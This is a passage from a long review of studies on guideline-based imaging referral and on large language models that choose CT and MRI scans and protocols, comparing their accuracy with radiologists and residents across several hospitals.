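In *Computed tomography referral guidelines adherence in Europe*, Singer, Saban and colleagues (2024) used the iGuide to audit 6,734 CT referrals from 125 centres in seven countries. Two radiologists scored each referral, and a third settled disagreements. Of the referrals they could score, 75% were fully appropriate (scores of 7 to 9) and 8% were inappropriate. The fully appropriate share ranged from 58% in Greece to 86% in Denmark.

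These figures depend partly on how the referrals were written and on gaps in the guideline. About 9.5% of referrals contained too little clinical information to score, ranging from 0.3% in Finland to 27% in Slovenia. A requested scan with no match among the iGuide's recommendations scored 0 and counted as inappropriate. The two radiologists put the same referral in opposite categories 3% of the time in Estonia and Finland and 14% of the time in Greece.

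Two smaller studies suggest the iGuide could improve ordering. In *Advancing acceptance*, the average score of CT requests rose from 6.62 before clinicians used the program to 7.88 after. The median was 8 in both periods, so the improvement came mostly from fewer very low scores. The comparison is weak because the second group had only 85 patients, they were about nine years younger on average, and surgeons ordered a larger share of their scans. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Impact of the ESR-iGuide Decision Support Tool* reports that the iGuide rated 70% of 300 CT referrals at another hospital "usually appropriate", and that the examinations it recommended had a lower estimated dose than those the doctors ordered.

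### One patient, conflicting ratings

The request "left flank pain, rule out stone" fits the first variant of the stone topic, which is sudden flank pain in someone with no recent history of stones. The panel rated CT without contrast "usually appropriate" for this variant. Gupta, Kalisz and colleagues (2023), in *ACR Appropriateness Criteria Acute Onset Flank Pain-Suspicion of Stone Disease (Urolithiasis)*, explain that this scan reliably shows a stone's location and size, and can also reveal complications and other causes of the pain. Ultrasound detects fewer stones.

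None of the four stone variants includes fever. A doctor who knows about the fever might look up kidney infection instead. For that condition, the American College of Radiology separates straightforward patients from complicated ones, such as people with diabetes or a weakened immune system. The patient summary *Acute Pyelonephritis* also counts stones and a blocked kidney as complications.

| Scan | Suspected stone, first scan | Suspected kidney infection, straightforward | Suspected kidney infection, complicated |
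|---|---|---|---|
| CT without contrast | Usually appropriate | Usually not appropriate | May be appropriate |
| CT with contrast | Usually not appropriate | Usually not appropriate | Usually appropriate |
| Ultrasound | May be appropriate (disagreement) | Usually not appropriate | May be appropriate |

The patient could fall into any of these columns. A stone blocking the kidney would make the infection complicated, but the doctor needs the scan to find it. Most doctors would probably scan this patient because of the fever, but whether to use contrast is harder to decide. The American criteria treat CT with and without contrast as different procedures, so the choice of scan and the choice of protocol overlap here.

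The patient's reduced kidney function and earlier contrast reaction do not appear in the stone variants either. The panels rate procedures for a typical patient and leave such details to the ordering doctor's judgement. The iGuide would probably give similar answers, because its ratings come from the same source. Its ranking would differ depending on whether the doctor entered a suspected stone or a suspected infection.

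### Asking for the scan or only for the topic

Doctors seldom consult the American criteria (less than 1% of physicians in one survey used them as their first resource), and researchers soon tried chatbots as an easier way to use them. In 2023 a Freiburg team led by Alexander Rau gave a chatbot the criteria, and it followed them better than radiologists or ordinary ChatGPT did, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Freiburg group unveils positive findings on Chatbot performance*. In *Generative pretrained transformer 4* (2024), GPT-4 was right in 66.5% of simplified scenarios and GPT-3.5 in 60.0%, not a significant difference. *Long-Context and Short-Context Supplemented GPT-4 Surpass Base GPT-4* (Eichbaum, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) found that a late-2023 GPT-4 followed the brain-imaging criteria better when it had extra context. These models are now several generations old, but later work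 also finds that supplying the guideline helps.

The most detailed study is *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment* (2025), by Yao, Chae and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. (This is not the Yao who led the Canadian BERT study.) The team built a set of 1,599 one-sentence patient descriptions, like those doctors use to introduce a patient to a colleague. Of these, 965 came from case reports in the journal JAMA and 145 from notes on real patients at a Boston hospital. GPT-3.5 generated 156, and the rest came from another journal and from exam questions.

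Two medical students, supervised by two radiologists, matched each description to one of the 224 topics in the American criteria. When several topics fit, they chose the most life-threatening one.

The team started with 2,513 cases and excluded 719 (29%) because the American criteria gave no guidance on the patient's main complaint. Some of these patients, such as those with a skin condition, would rarely need a scan. But any hospital that uses such a program will see similar patients, and a model that must always assign a topic will assign one to them too. The team separately tested whether models could identify cases where no topic applied, and suggested making this check a first step in future programs.

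The researchers compared two ways of using a model. In the first, the model read the description and named a scan. In the second, the model named only the topic, and an ordinary program then looked up which scans the College's panel had rated appropriate. They scored the answers with this formula:

imaging accuracy = |P ∩ K| / |P|

P is the set of scans the program proposed, K is the set of scans that are appropriate under the correct topic, and the bars mean the number of scans in a set. For a suspected lung clot, for example, K contains a CT scan of the lung arteries and a nuclear medicine scan. A program that proposes only the CT scores 1, and one that also proposes an unnecessary chest X-ray scores 0.5.

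With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the topic method improved imaging accuracy by at least 40% in all five groups of cases. In every group, it also reduced needless scans (proposing a scan when the right answer was no imaging) and missed scans (answering "no imaging" when the patient needed a scan). When the researchers asked the model directly, it often proposed needless scans and sometimes missed necessary ones.

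Asking Claude to reason step by step improved its choice of topic by up to 17% but made no significant difference to the scans it proposed. Many of the wrong topics were close to the right one. For example, a model that confuses blunt trauma with a penetrating wound still proposes the same set of X-rays.

Another weakness of the topic method is that it uses only one variant per topic, the one the team judged most typical, although the American criteria give separate advice for each variant. For a suspected lung clot, the team kept the variant in which a clot is very likely and a CT scan is appropriate. The program would therefore propose a CT even for a patient with a low or intermediate chance of a clot and a negative D-dimer, for whom the College recommends no imaging. The scoring would not count this as an error, because the team used the same table to work out the correct answers, so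 the real rate of needless scans could be higher than the study found.

Given only the request for the flank-pain patient, the model would almost certainly pick the stone topic, and the lookup would return CT without contrast. If the model also saw the fever, it might pick kidney infection. The program would then propose either CT with contrast or no scan, depending on which variant the team had kept.

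*Evidence Is All You Need* (Yao, Chae and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, lists the models' common errors. Models assumed symptoms that the description did not mention, invented topics such as "Hirsutism", and confused children's topics with adults'. They also failed to connect symptoms that pointed to one serious disease. For example, when a woman on peritoneal dialysis had severe belly pain and cloudy dialysis fluid, the models chose "Acute Nonlocalized Abdominal Pain" instead of "Sepsis". A model could miss the link between flank pain and fever in the same way.

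The reference answers also changed between versions of the paper. For a 49-year-old smoker with four months of breathlessness and a dry cough, the correct topic was "Lung Cancer Screening" in the 2024 version but "Chronic cough" in the published paper.

### Compared with doctors' own orders

Yao and colleagues also compared the topic method with what doctors had ordered for 117 emergency cases at the Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Two radiologists and two medical students agreed on the best scans for each case.

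| Measure | Doctors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging accuracy | 39.3% | 58.0% | 61.5% |
| Needless scans (share of patients) | 7.8% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Missed scans (share of patients) | 6.0% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Scans per patient | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.54 |

Both models' choices fitted the guideline better than the doctors' did, though only Claude's advantage was statistically significant. The models hardly differed from the doctors on needless scans, as the rates of 6.9% and 7.8% differ by about one patient. Claude also proposed 30% more scans per patient. Some of these may have been alternatives, since the lookup returns every scan rated appropriate and a doctor would order only one. But the needless-scan rate counts only patients who needed no imaging, so it excludes unnecessary second scans for patients who did need imaging.

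The comparison was probably unfair to the doctors. The researchers cut the notes down to the patient's history and vital signs and chose the best scans from those. The doctors' actual orders came from the full discharge summaries and may have reflected blood tests or changes in the patient's condition during the stay. The two models' choices overlapped by 65.5% with each other but by only about 10% with the doctors'. Such a large gap suggests that the models and the doctors were partly answering different questions.

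### Doctors with a model's advice

The same team then tested whether the advice helps people choose scans. They recruited 23 medical students and seven emergency medicine residents and gave each of them 50 invented cases based on real patients. Participants had about a minute per case to pick from a menu of 1,150 types of scan. For a random half of the cases, they also saw Claude's recommendation.

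Participants chose a correct scan in 15.8% of cases without the advice and in 25.0% with it. The estimated gain was 8.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 14.0) after adjusting for case difficulty and participants' experience. Needless and missed scans did not change significantly.

The advice clearly helped, but even with it participants were wrong three times out of four. Some of those errors are due to the test, which had participants choose from 1,150 options in a minute, unlike in a real emergency department. Participants also often ignored the advice. Their agreement with Claude's recommendation rose by only 14 percentage points when they could see it. All were volunteers from one university, and most were students. The researchers point out that residents at large academic hospitals may not learn to order by the American criteria.

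### European CT referrals

Saban, Alon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of CT referral justification using clinical decision support*, used referrals for 6,356 patients from the European audit described above. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku each patient's age, sex, status and clinical background, the referrer's specialty, and the reason for the scan. They compared the models and independent radiologists with the iGuide.

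The radiologists agreed with the iGuide on the type of examination in 92.4% of cases, GPT-4 in 88.8% and Claude 3 Haiku in 85.2%. The radiologists also agreed with it more often on the part of the body, at 82.6% compared with 75.3% to 77.8% for the models.

The gap between the radiologists and the models is wider than it looks. Nearly all the referrals were for CT, so a program that always answered "CT" would score well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

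κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The radiologists' kappa was 0.72, GPT-4's was 0.335 and Claude 3 Haiku's was 0.186. GPT-4's 88.8% agreement is only a small improvement on the roughly 83% that chance alone would have produced, as calculated from its agreement rate and kappa.

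The study could not measure whether the models would prevent needless scans, because every patient had already been scanned and the prompt asked for an examination each time. The researchers also told the models that no MRI scanner was available, because otherwise the models suggested MRI for 15% to 20% of patients. Some of those suggestions may have been right, since the radiologists in the audit often recommended MRI instead of CT.

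Claude 3 Haiku recommended contrast for 93% of patients, while the iGuide recommended it for 44%. GPT-4's accuracy on contrast is 71.2% in the paper's results but 57.4% in its abstract. The radiologists scored 46.6%, apparently because nearly half their entries did not mention contrast and the researchers counted these as wrong. When the radiologists did state a choice, they were right about 91% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 is better than radiologists at deciding on contrast.

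### Scenarios written from the guideline

Models score much higher when researchers write the cases from the guideline. *Evaluating Large Language Models for imaging modality selection* (Çamur, Cesur and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 120 scenarios drawn from the American criteria and 120 more realistic ones, in which patients had several conditions or unusual symptoms, and compared the models with four clinicians and four radiologists. Applied Radiology's *AI Outperforms Clinicians in Imaging Decisions, Study Shows* (2025) lists the models as ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, but it gives results for DeepSeek-R1, which is also the name in the paper's abstract.

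DeepSeek-R1 chose an appropriate scan in 98.3% of the guideline scenarios, and the other models were not significantly worse. It was again the best model on the realistic scenarios, where it matched a newly qualified radiologist and did better than the clinicians and the radiologist in training.

That 98.3% is far above the 58.0% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on the Boston cases, and the wording of the cases probably explains much of the difference. Scenarios taken from the guideline include the details that separate one variant from another, which real requests often leave out. The guideline is also public, so the models may have seen it in training. The realistic scenarios are a better test, but they are still complete descriptions written by researchers.

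The models were also less consistent over time than across prompts. Three differently worded prompts produced identical recommendations, but when the researchers repeated the same scenarios much later, agreement (kappa) between the old and new answers ranged from 0.51 to 0.79. A hospital could therefore get different advice about the same patient months apart, perhaps because the company had updated the model.

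### Whether advice depends on who the patient is

A model could also give different advice because of a patient's age, sex, race or income. Age should affect the choice, because children are more sensitive to radiation than adults, and the American criteria have separate topics for them. But the models in the Pennsylvania study sometimes chose an adult topic for a child. For a 4-year-old with a cough and a runny nose, a model chose an adult topic on acute respiratory illness instead of the topic on pneumonia in children.

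A model trained on past orders could also learn to repeat differences in how groups are treated. In the audit by Singer and colleagues, 71% of women's CT scans in Belgium were fully appropriate, compared with 81% of men's. Estonia had a smaller gap in the same direction, and the other five countries had no significant difference. In Greece, 50% of scans at private centres were fully appropriate, compared with 72% at public ones. Singer and colleagues do not explain these gaps.

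To check directly for bias by income or race, researchers can give a model the same case several times, changing only that detail, and compare the scans it proposes. Neither the Pennsylvania team nor Saban's did this. Yao and colleagues say researchers should check that such tools work fairly for different groups of patients before hospitals use them. The topic method may offer some protection, because a patient's stated income could change the scan only by changing the topic. When a model names the scan itself, income could affect the answer directly.

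### Agreement with a guideline and benefit to patients

Nearly all the accuracy figures in these studies measure agreement with a guideline, or with experts applying one. A patient benefits only if the scan leads to better care, and none of the studies followed patients to find out whether it did. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Appropriateness Criteria Overview* applies the same standard to the criteria, which are valid "if they lead to better outcomes". Some ratings rest on limited evidence and divided votes, so a model that agreed with every rating could repeat the panel's mistakes.

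The main argument for judging a scan by a panel's rating, rather than by the patient's outcome, is that a doctor has to decide before anyone knows the outcome. The rating estimates the expected benefit and harm, using more evidence than one doctor can review during a shift. Outcomes are also a poor measure of a single scan, because the illness and the treatment usually affect them far more than the scan does. And doctors differ widely in how often they order scans for similar patients, so some must be ordering too many or too few.

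The reply is most convincing where the panel agreed and gave a very high or very low rating. If a model flags a scan that nearly every expert rated 1 or 2, the patient is probably better off without it. The reply is much weaker for ratings in the middle, and for patients who fit several variants or none. Yao and colleagues make a similar point about people with several conditions or earlier scans, and recommend that doctors use the model's advice alongside their own judgement. The flank-pain patient is such a case, and a model could agree perfectly with the stone topic while missing the infection.

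Better evidence would come from a trial in emergency departments in which only some doctors saw the model's advice. Researchers could then compare the number of scans, the radiation dose, missed diagnoses and return visits between the two groups. Without the last two measures, a model that simply discouraged scanning would look like a success.

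## Whether the chosen protocol is the right one

Suppose the flank-pain patient does need a CT scan. Several of the department's protocols would probably answer the doctor's question, and two experienced radiologists could pick different ones without either being wrong. A program's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on whose choice the researchers count as correct and how they score different proposals.

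### How researchers define the right answer

Researchers call the correct answer the reference standard. To make one, they usually take past requests, hide the protocol that staff originally assigned, and ask two or more experienced radiologists to choose a protocol independently. The protocol they agree on becomes the reference. If they disagree, they discuss the case or bring in a third radiologist.

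Some studies set the reference in a simpler way. *Automated MRI protocoling in neuroradiology in the era of large language models* had a single neuroradiologist with 13 years of experience set the reference for its 100 MRI cases, so one person's habits counted as correct. Other studies take the answers from a published guideline, or ask experts to rate each proposal without first agreeing on an answer.

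The reference also depends on whether the radiologists see the patient's record or only the request.

The simplest score is the share of exact matches, but it treats every other answer as equally wrong. If the reference for the flank-pain patient is the low-dose stone scan, a CT urogram and a head CT both count as errors, even though the urogram would still find the stone and the head CT would be useless.

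In a study of abdominal and pelvic CT published in January 2026, Buckley and colleagues used four grades instead. An exact match is the reference protocol itself. An equal alternative is a different protocol that would serve the patient just as well. A reasonable but inferior protocol would give a usable scan, but a better choice was available. An inappropriate protocol is unfit to answer the clinical question or unsafe for the patient. Buckley's team called a proposal optimal if it received either of the top two grades.

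### One proposal scored four ways

Suppose a program reads "left flank pain, rule out stone" and proposes the low-dose stone scan, and four panels of radiologists score that proposal as follows.

| What the panel saw | Panel's own choice | Grade for the stone scan | Exact match | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | Low-dose stone scan | Exact match | Yes | Yes |
| Full record | Ordinary-dose scan without contrast | Equal alternative | No | Yes |
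| Full record | Single-phase scan with contrast | Reasonable but inferior | No | No |
| Full record | Single-phase scan with contrast | Inappropriate | No | No |

The second panel avoids contrast because of the patient's kidney function and earlier reaction, and thinks a low-dose scan would work just as well. The last two panels worry more about infection and would give contrast with precautions. They disagree only about whether the stone scan would be acceptable. One accepts it because it would at least show a blocked kidney, which is the emergency, while the other rejects it because it could miss an abscess.

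A study that uses the first kind of panel measures how well a program reads requests, but it cannot detect that the program missed the fever, because the panel missed it too. Using the fourth kind comes closer to measuring what happens to patients, although it penalises the program for not using information it never received.

The middle two grades are probably the hardest to separate, since both describe usable scans. The boundary between them determines which proposals count as optimal, so a lenient panel can rate considerably more of the same proposals optimal.

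### GPT-4o and abdominal CT in Toronto

Buckley's team at the University of Toronto drew 1,448 patients at random from 29,114 who had abdominal or pelvic CT in the first half of 2024. The team used 300 patients to refine the prompt and 600 to fine-tune a second version of GPT-4o, and kept the other 548 for the test. Two subspecialist radiologists chose a protocol for each patient without seeing the original choice, and discussed any disagreement with a third. The MRI physicist Hung Do summarises the method in *Test Post* (2026).

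GPT-4o received the seven-page prompt described earlier. The team compared both its proposals and the protocols that staff had originally assigned against the same reference. Yee gives the numbers of exact matches, optimal protocols and inappropriate protocols, and the numbers for the two middle grades follow by subtraction.

| Grade | GPT-4o with the prompt | Original human choice |
|---|---|---|
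| Exact match | 497 (90.7%) | 417 (76.1%) |
| Equal alternative | 30 (5.5%) | 67 (12.2%) |
| Reasonable but inferior | 14 (2.6%) | 51 (9.3%) |
| Inappropriate | 7 (1.3%) | 13 (2.4%) |

GPT-4o proposed an optimal protocol for 96.2% of patients, and the staff did so for 88.3%, a difference of 7.9 percentage points. Counting only exact matches would have overstated the model's lead at 14.6 points, because about half of the staff's mismatches were equally good alternatives.

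GPT-4o chose an optimal protocol for 43 more patients than the staff did. It chose 37 fewer protocols graded "reasonable but inferior" and six fewer graded inappropriate, so the main benefit was a better scan for patients who would otherwise have had a usable one. The difference in inappropriate protocols, 7 for GPT-4o against 13 for the staff, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

Headlines about the study compared GPT-4o with radiologists, but residents and fellows (qualified doctors training further in a subspecialty) had chosen some of the original protocols. Hall compares GPT-4o with each group separately.

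| Who chose the original protocol | Exact match: staff | Exact match: GPT-4o | Optimal: staff | Optimal: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 79.4% | 91.3% | 89.4% | 95.4% |
| Fellows | 74.9% | 90% | 87.7% | 95.4% |
| Residents | 72.1% | 91% | 87.4% | 99.1% |

GPT-4o also did better than the fully trained radiologists, though by a smaller margin than against the residents. The three groups of staff did not differ significantly in exact matches (p = 0.3). If lack of knowledge had caused most of the mismatches, the radiologists should have been further ahead of the residents. Interruptions and personal habits may explain more of the mismatches.

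The staff may also have had information that the panel lacked. According to Hall, the study did not cover conversations with referring doctors or details from the electronic record. If a doctor had phoned to say that a patient's kidneys were failing, and the radiologist had therefore left out contrast, the panel could have marked a good decision as a mismatch.

Fine-tuning gave the same result as prompting alone, with optimal protocols for 527 of the 548 patients. This is good evidence that a careful prompt was enough for this department, but weaker evidence against fine-tuning in general, because the team trained on only 300 patients, about seven per protocol on average. Rare protocols would have had fewer examples or none.

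### Whether the department's own rules favour the model

Yee reports that the radiologists set the Toronto reference "in consultation with institutional guidelines". GPT-4o had the department's rules in its prompt for every patient, while the staff had mostly worked from memory during ordinary shifts. The comparison therefore partly measured how closely each followed the written rules, which gave GPT-4o an advantage.

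The prompt may have given GPT-4o a second advantage. The team revised it repeatedly using the first 300 patients and tested the model on 548 new ones, but according to Do, the same radiologists set the reference for the whole study. Each revision could have moved the prompt closer to those radiologists' preferences, including in situations that the guidelines do not cover.

The argument for the comparison is that the task is to follow the department's rules. Departments write protocol guidelines so that patients with the same problem get the same scan, and a resident who forgets a rule has made an error by the department's standard. Rajesh Bhayana, one of Buckley's co-authors, told Hall that the model he uses in practice has helped the department's radiologists choose protocols more consistently. A hospital that wants consistency can reasonably count the 96.2% as a success.

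The score depends on the quality of the rules. If the rule for suspected stones does not mention fever, the model and the panel could both choose the stone scan for an infected patient, and the study would record an exact match.

Giving people the same rules as the model helps to show how much of the model's lead came from the rules. In Berlin, two general radiologists and two first-year residents chose from the department's 63 MRI protocols under the same conditions as the model. They scored 79% to 83% for choosing sequences, and GPT-4o with retrieval scored 81%. The first-year residents did as well as radiologists with seven years of experience.

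The Singapore study, *Initial Insights Into an Institutional Secure Large Language Model*, had a similar result. Two general radiologists had the same protocol guidance and the same extracts from the patients' records as the model, a version of Claude 3.5. The model and its fixed rules got both the body region and the contrast decision right for 93.1% of 608 outpatient MRI requests, compared with 91.4% and 92.1% for the radiologists. The differences were not significant.

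The model had no clear lead in either study. This suggests that a good part of GPT-4o's lead in Toronto came from the rules, but does not prove it, because both were MRI studies and the Singapore one required much less detail than a choice among 40 CT protocols. A department could check this with little effort by asking its staff to choose protocols again for a sample of old requests, without interruptions and with the guidelines open.

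### When half the requests need the routine scan

Sacoransky and colleagues counted only exact matches as correct for their three models. The 87.7% for their best model, o1-mini, is therefore comparable with GPT-4o's 90.7% in Toronto, not with the 96.2%, which also counts equal alternatives. About 37 of o1-mini's 300 proposals differed from the reference, but some may have been just as good, since several protocols can suit the same patient. In Toronto, 30 of GPT-4o's 51 mismatches were equal alternatives. If the proportion were similar for o1-mini, about 95% of its proposals would be optimal, but this is a guess because nobody graded the mismatches.

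In *Automating Abdominal CT Protocoling with LLMs*, nearly half of the requests needed the routine scan of the abdomen and pelvis, so a program that always proposed this scan would have been right almost half the time. The other common protocols were the stone scan and a combined scan of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. Overall accuracy is thus a poor guide to how well the models handled the remaining 17 protocols. For example, a model that was right for 95% of the routine half could reach 87.7% overall by being right for only about 80% of the other half.

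The models' mistakes differed in their likely consequences. When o3-mini proposed a specialised protocol instead of the routine one, the patient might have had extra phases or unusual contrast timing, but the scan would probably still have been usable. The same model sometimes proposed the wrong protocol for patients who needed CT angiography, which is timed to show the arteries. This is more worrying because a scan taken at the wrong moment can miss a blocked artery. In the flank-pain patient, such a scan could miss a renal infarct.

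Accuracy was similar for emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients, but with only 300 requests split among the three groups, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The models were worse at deciding how urgent a scan was, and o1-mini matched the reference on priority in 83.0% of cases.

Sacoransky's team created its own reference for the study instead of using the protocols that staff had assigned at the time. The results therefore do not show whether the models would have done better than the department's staff.

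### Picking an MRI protocol or composing one

For MRI, a model can pick a named protocol from the department's list, as in CT, or choose the individual sequences itself. Choosing sequences is more flexible, which helps when a patient needs a standard protocol plus one extra sequence, but it also gives the model many more ways to make a mistake.

Researchers need a score that gives partial credit for a list of sequences. The Berlin team compared each proposed list with the reference and deducted marks for missing or unnecessary sequences. The order of the sequences did not matter. A model that chose the wrong protocol could still earn marks for the sequences it shared with the right one, so GPT-4o's improvement from 43% to 81% with retrieval does not mean that 81 of the 100 patients would have had exactly the right scan.

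The Berlin task also differed from daily work. The team took the clinical questions from finished radiology reports, where they may be tidier than in doctors' original requests. Readers and models had to choose one protocol without changing it, although a radiologist might normally add sequences from another.

In *Evaluating large language model-generated brain MRI protocols*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Munich asked models to compose the full list of sequences for each case. They altered 150 real requests to make them anonymous. Two neuroradiologists wrote a reference list for each case from 27 available sequences and settled their differences by consensus. The neuroradiologists also marked the critical sequences, those whose absence would force staff to repeat the examination.

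The researchers then counted errors with what they called an accuracy index:

accuracy index = missing sequences + redundant sequences

A lower index is better, despite its name. If the reference contains five sequences and the model lists six, four of which are in the reference, one sequence is missing and two are redundant, so the index is 3. The reference lists contained 5.5 sequences on average.

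Each model worked once with only brief notes on the less common sequences and once with the hospital's 20 standard protocols and an explanation of what each sequence is for.

| Model | Index without local protocols | Index with local protocols | Critical sequences missed per patient, with local protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.65 | 1.94 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 3.11 | 2.23 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.42 | 2.37 | 0.21 |
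| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.95 | 2.75 | 0.14 |

Two residents with about a year and a half of neuroradiology experience, who could consult the standard protocols, both scored 1.77. With the local protocols, o3-mini scored a similar 1.94, adding 1.07 unnecessary sequences per patient and leaving out 0.87. One resident added 0.72 and left out 1.05, and the other added 0.60 and left out 1.17. Following the model's advice would tend to make scans longer, while following a resident's would be more likely to leave out a needed sequence.

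The index weights missing and redundant sequences equally, although a missing one can do more harm. Qwen2.5-72B had the worst index because it proposed so many unnecessary sequences, but it missed the fewest critical ones. It might suit a hospital that mainly wanted to avoid repeat scans, but not one with a long waiting list.

The local protocols helped mostly by reducing the number of redundant sequences the models proposed. For o3-mini, redundant sequences fell from 1.75 to 1.07 per patient. The total number of missing sequences hardly changed, although fewer of them were critical. In 65% of the cases, the reference list matched none of the standard protocols, so the models could not have done well by copying one. Having the department's rules was therefore probably less of an advantage here than in Toronto.

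The neuroradiologists agreed with each other on 96% of decisions about whether to include a sequence, which comes to about one difference per patient across 27 sequences. The two residents differed from each other by about two sequences per patient. An index of 1.94 is therefore not very far from the disagreement between two specialists.

### Composing a protocol without local rules

Terzis, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 for automated sequence-level determination of MRI protocols*, gave GPT-4 no local protocols. The Cologne team asked it in one sentence for a detailed protocol to confirm or exclude the suspected diagnosis. They used 100 real requests, 25 each from cardiac, brain, musculoskeletal and cancer imaging. Two residents, with two and five years of MRI experience, did the same task.

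Five specialist radiologists together rated every proposal from 1 to 5 for completeness, quality and usefulness, following the guidelines of international societies, with no reference protocol for comparison. They did not know who had written each proposal, although the model's style may sometimes have revealed which proposals were its own.

GPT-4's median scores were 3 for completeness and 4 for both quality and usefulness, the same as the two-year resident's. The five-year resident's were 4, 5 and 5. Despite having the same medians as the two-year resident, GPT-4 was more reliable. Scores of 1 or 2, which mark a significant error or a protocol with no practical advantage, made up 17% of GPT-4's ratings, 31% of the two-year resident's and 6% of the five-year resident's.

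GPT-4 did worst on musculoskeletal scans. For knees, it often proposed an important fat-suppressed sequence in one plane instead of three, which lowered the ratings in 5 of the 25 musculoskeletal cases. In brain imaging, it tended to add a redundant sequence. In 8 of 25 cancer cases, it left out subtraction images, which help show where contrast has collected.

The hospital's lead MRI radiographer judged 95% of GPT-4's protocols usable, meaning that the radiographer could build them from the sequences installed on the scanners without calling a radiologist. A protocol can meet that standard and still omit something important. The researchers also excluded 15 requests with too little clinical information, so GPT-4 was not tested on some of the hardest cases a department receives.

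*Chat GPT-4 shows high agreement in MRI protocol selection* (Bendella, Wichtmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from Bonn, shows the contrast between picking and composing most clearly. ChatGPT-4 received the patient's age, sex and clinical information, and a list of the department's protocols with the time each sequence takes. It had to pick a protocol and add sequences if necessary.

The team graded each choice as "identical" (the same protocol and the same extra sequences), "acceptable" (a different choice that would still answer the question) or "unacceptable" (one that would not). "Acceptable" covers both of Buckley's middle grades, so the scale has no equivalent of his "optimal".

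For 1,001 requests at the hospital's own neuroradiology department, one radiologist graded 989 proposals identical and 2 unacceptable, and another graded 943 identical and 7 unacceptable. These scores are much higher than Berlin's. Three protocols accounted for 63% of the cases, which probably made the task easier, and only 11% of the patients needed extra sequences. In Munich, where the panel wrote each list sequence by sequence, 65% of the reference lists departed from the standard protocols. How often patients seem to need a tailored protocol may depend on how researchers ask the question.

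The team then asked ChatGPT-4 to compose its own protocols for the same patients, keeping them diagnostically complete but as short as possible. Radiologists approved 766 of the 1,001 protocols (76.5%), and the approved ones saved an average of 3 minutes 51 seconds, or 17% of the scanning time. Nearly a quarter were not approved, whereas the model's choices from the ready-made list had been unacceptable for less than 1% of patients. The time saved might still be worthwhile if a radiologist checks every protocol, although checking also takes time.

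### Moving to another hospital

The two abdominal CT studies each tested a model in the hospital whose rules were in the prompt. Another department could not simply copy the Toronto prompt, because its protocols, protocol names and preferences would differ. *Automated Prediction of Radiological Protocols Using Retrieval Augmented Generation* names variation between sites as one of the obstacles to automation even within a single organisation, the Mayo Clinic.

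A prompted model should be easier to move to another department, since staff can replace the list of protocols and keep the rest of the prompt. Bendella and colleagues tested this on 300 patients in the Netherlands, using the same prompt with the Dutch department's protocols in place of their own. Two other radiologists judged 277 (92%) and 270 (90%) of the model's choices identical to their own, and none unacceptable. The model also made no unacceptable choices for 200 patients from the general radiology department in Bonn. Choosing from a supplied list therefore transferred well, although a few hundred cases are too few to rule out a small rate of serious errors.

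Radiologists approved only 140 of the 300 protocol lists (46.7%) that ChatGPT-4 composed for the Dutch patients, compared with 76.5% in Bonn. Bendella and colleagues suggest that the Dutch protocols left less to cut because they were already shorter, averaging 18.5 minutes compared with 22 in Bonn.

That explanation is plausible, because the approved protocols apparently had to be both diagnostically acceptable and shorter than the standard. Some Dutch lists may have failed only because they saved no time. The Dutch patients also had different problems, including ear, nose and throat conditions, and different radiologists judged the lists. The fall from 76.5% to 46.7% is therefore a poor measure of how many patients would have had an inadequate scan, but it does show that a hospital cannot assume it will get another hospital's results.

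Models might transfer better between hospitals in specialties where hospitals follow the same standard. Terzis and colleagues suggest this partly explains why GPT-4 did well in cardiac and brain imaging, which have widely recognised protocols, and less well in joint imaging, where American and European societies publish separate guidelines and many practices adapt their knee scans. Their evidence comes from one hospital and 25 cases per specialty, so the explanation is tentative.

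In *Could the Utilization of Large Language Models Contribute to Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Çamur, Cesur and colleagues (2025) tested whether models already knew a national guideline, the Turkish Society of Radiology's 2018 standards. For each of 105 invented cases, the models had to name the one MRI sequence that was indispensable under those standards. The prompt named the guideline but did not include its text.

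Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in 83.8% of cases, and the other seven models in 56% to 69%. Two senior radiologists scored 87.6% and 89.5%, two junior radiologists 68.6% and 64.8%, and the residents between 50% and 60%. According to the abstract, Claude outperformed the senior radiologists on these cases, but in the results both of them scored higher. Most of the models would have been unreliable sources for the national standard. Naming one key sequence is also much easier than writing a whole protocol.

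Any hospital adopting such a program would need to test it on its own requests. Bendella and colleagues propose a further check of about 30 requests after each major update to the model. This check would detect when a prompt had stopped working, but with so few cases it would probably miss a small rise in rare errors.

### Newer models

Most of these studies tested older models than hospitals can now use. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024, and studies take so long to publish that the models they tested are a generation or more behind.

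The Munich results allow a rough comparison between a better model and better information. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, a newer model designed to reason in steps, lowered the index by 0.46 when neither model had the local protocols. Giving GPT-4o the protocols lowered it by 0.88. In Sacoransky's study, the two reasoning models performed about as well as GPT-4o. For the leading models of that period, the information in the prompt mattered more than the choice of model.

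In *Reliability of Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 4.1, DeepSeek V3*, Licu, Muscogiuri and colleagues (2026) asked four models to write heart MRI protocols for 140 invented patients, following the 2020 guidelines of the Society for Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the reference on 71.5% of sequences, GPT-4.1 on 68.6%, DeepSeek V3 on 68.3% and Claude Opus 4 on 63.6%.

The models identified mandatory sequences (kappa 0.69 to 0.74) much better than optional ones (kappa 0.20 to 0.32). Radiologists have some freedom in choosing optional sequences, so many of the mismatches there may be harmless.

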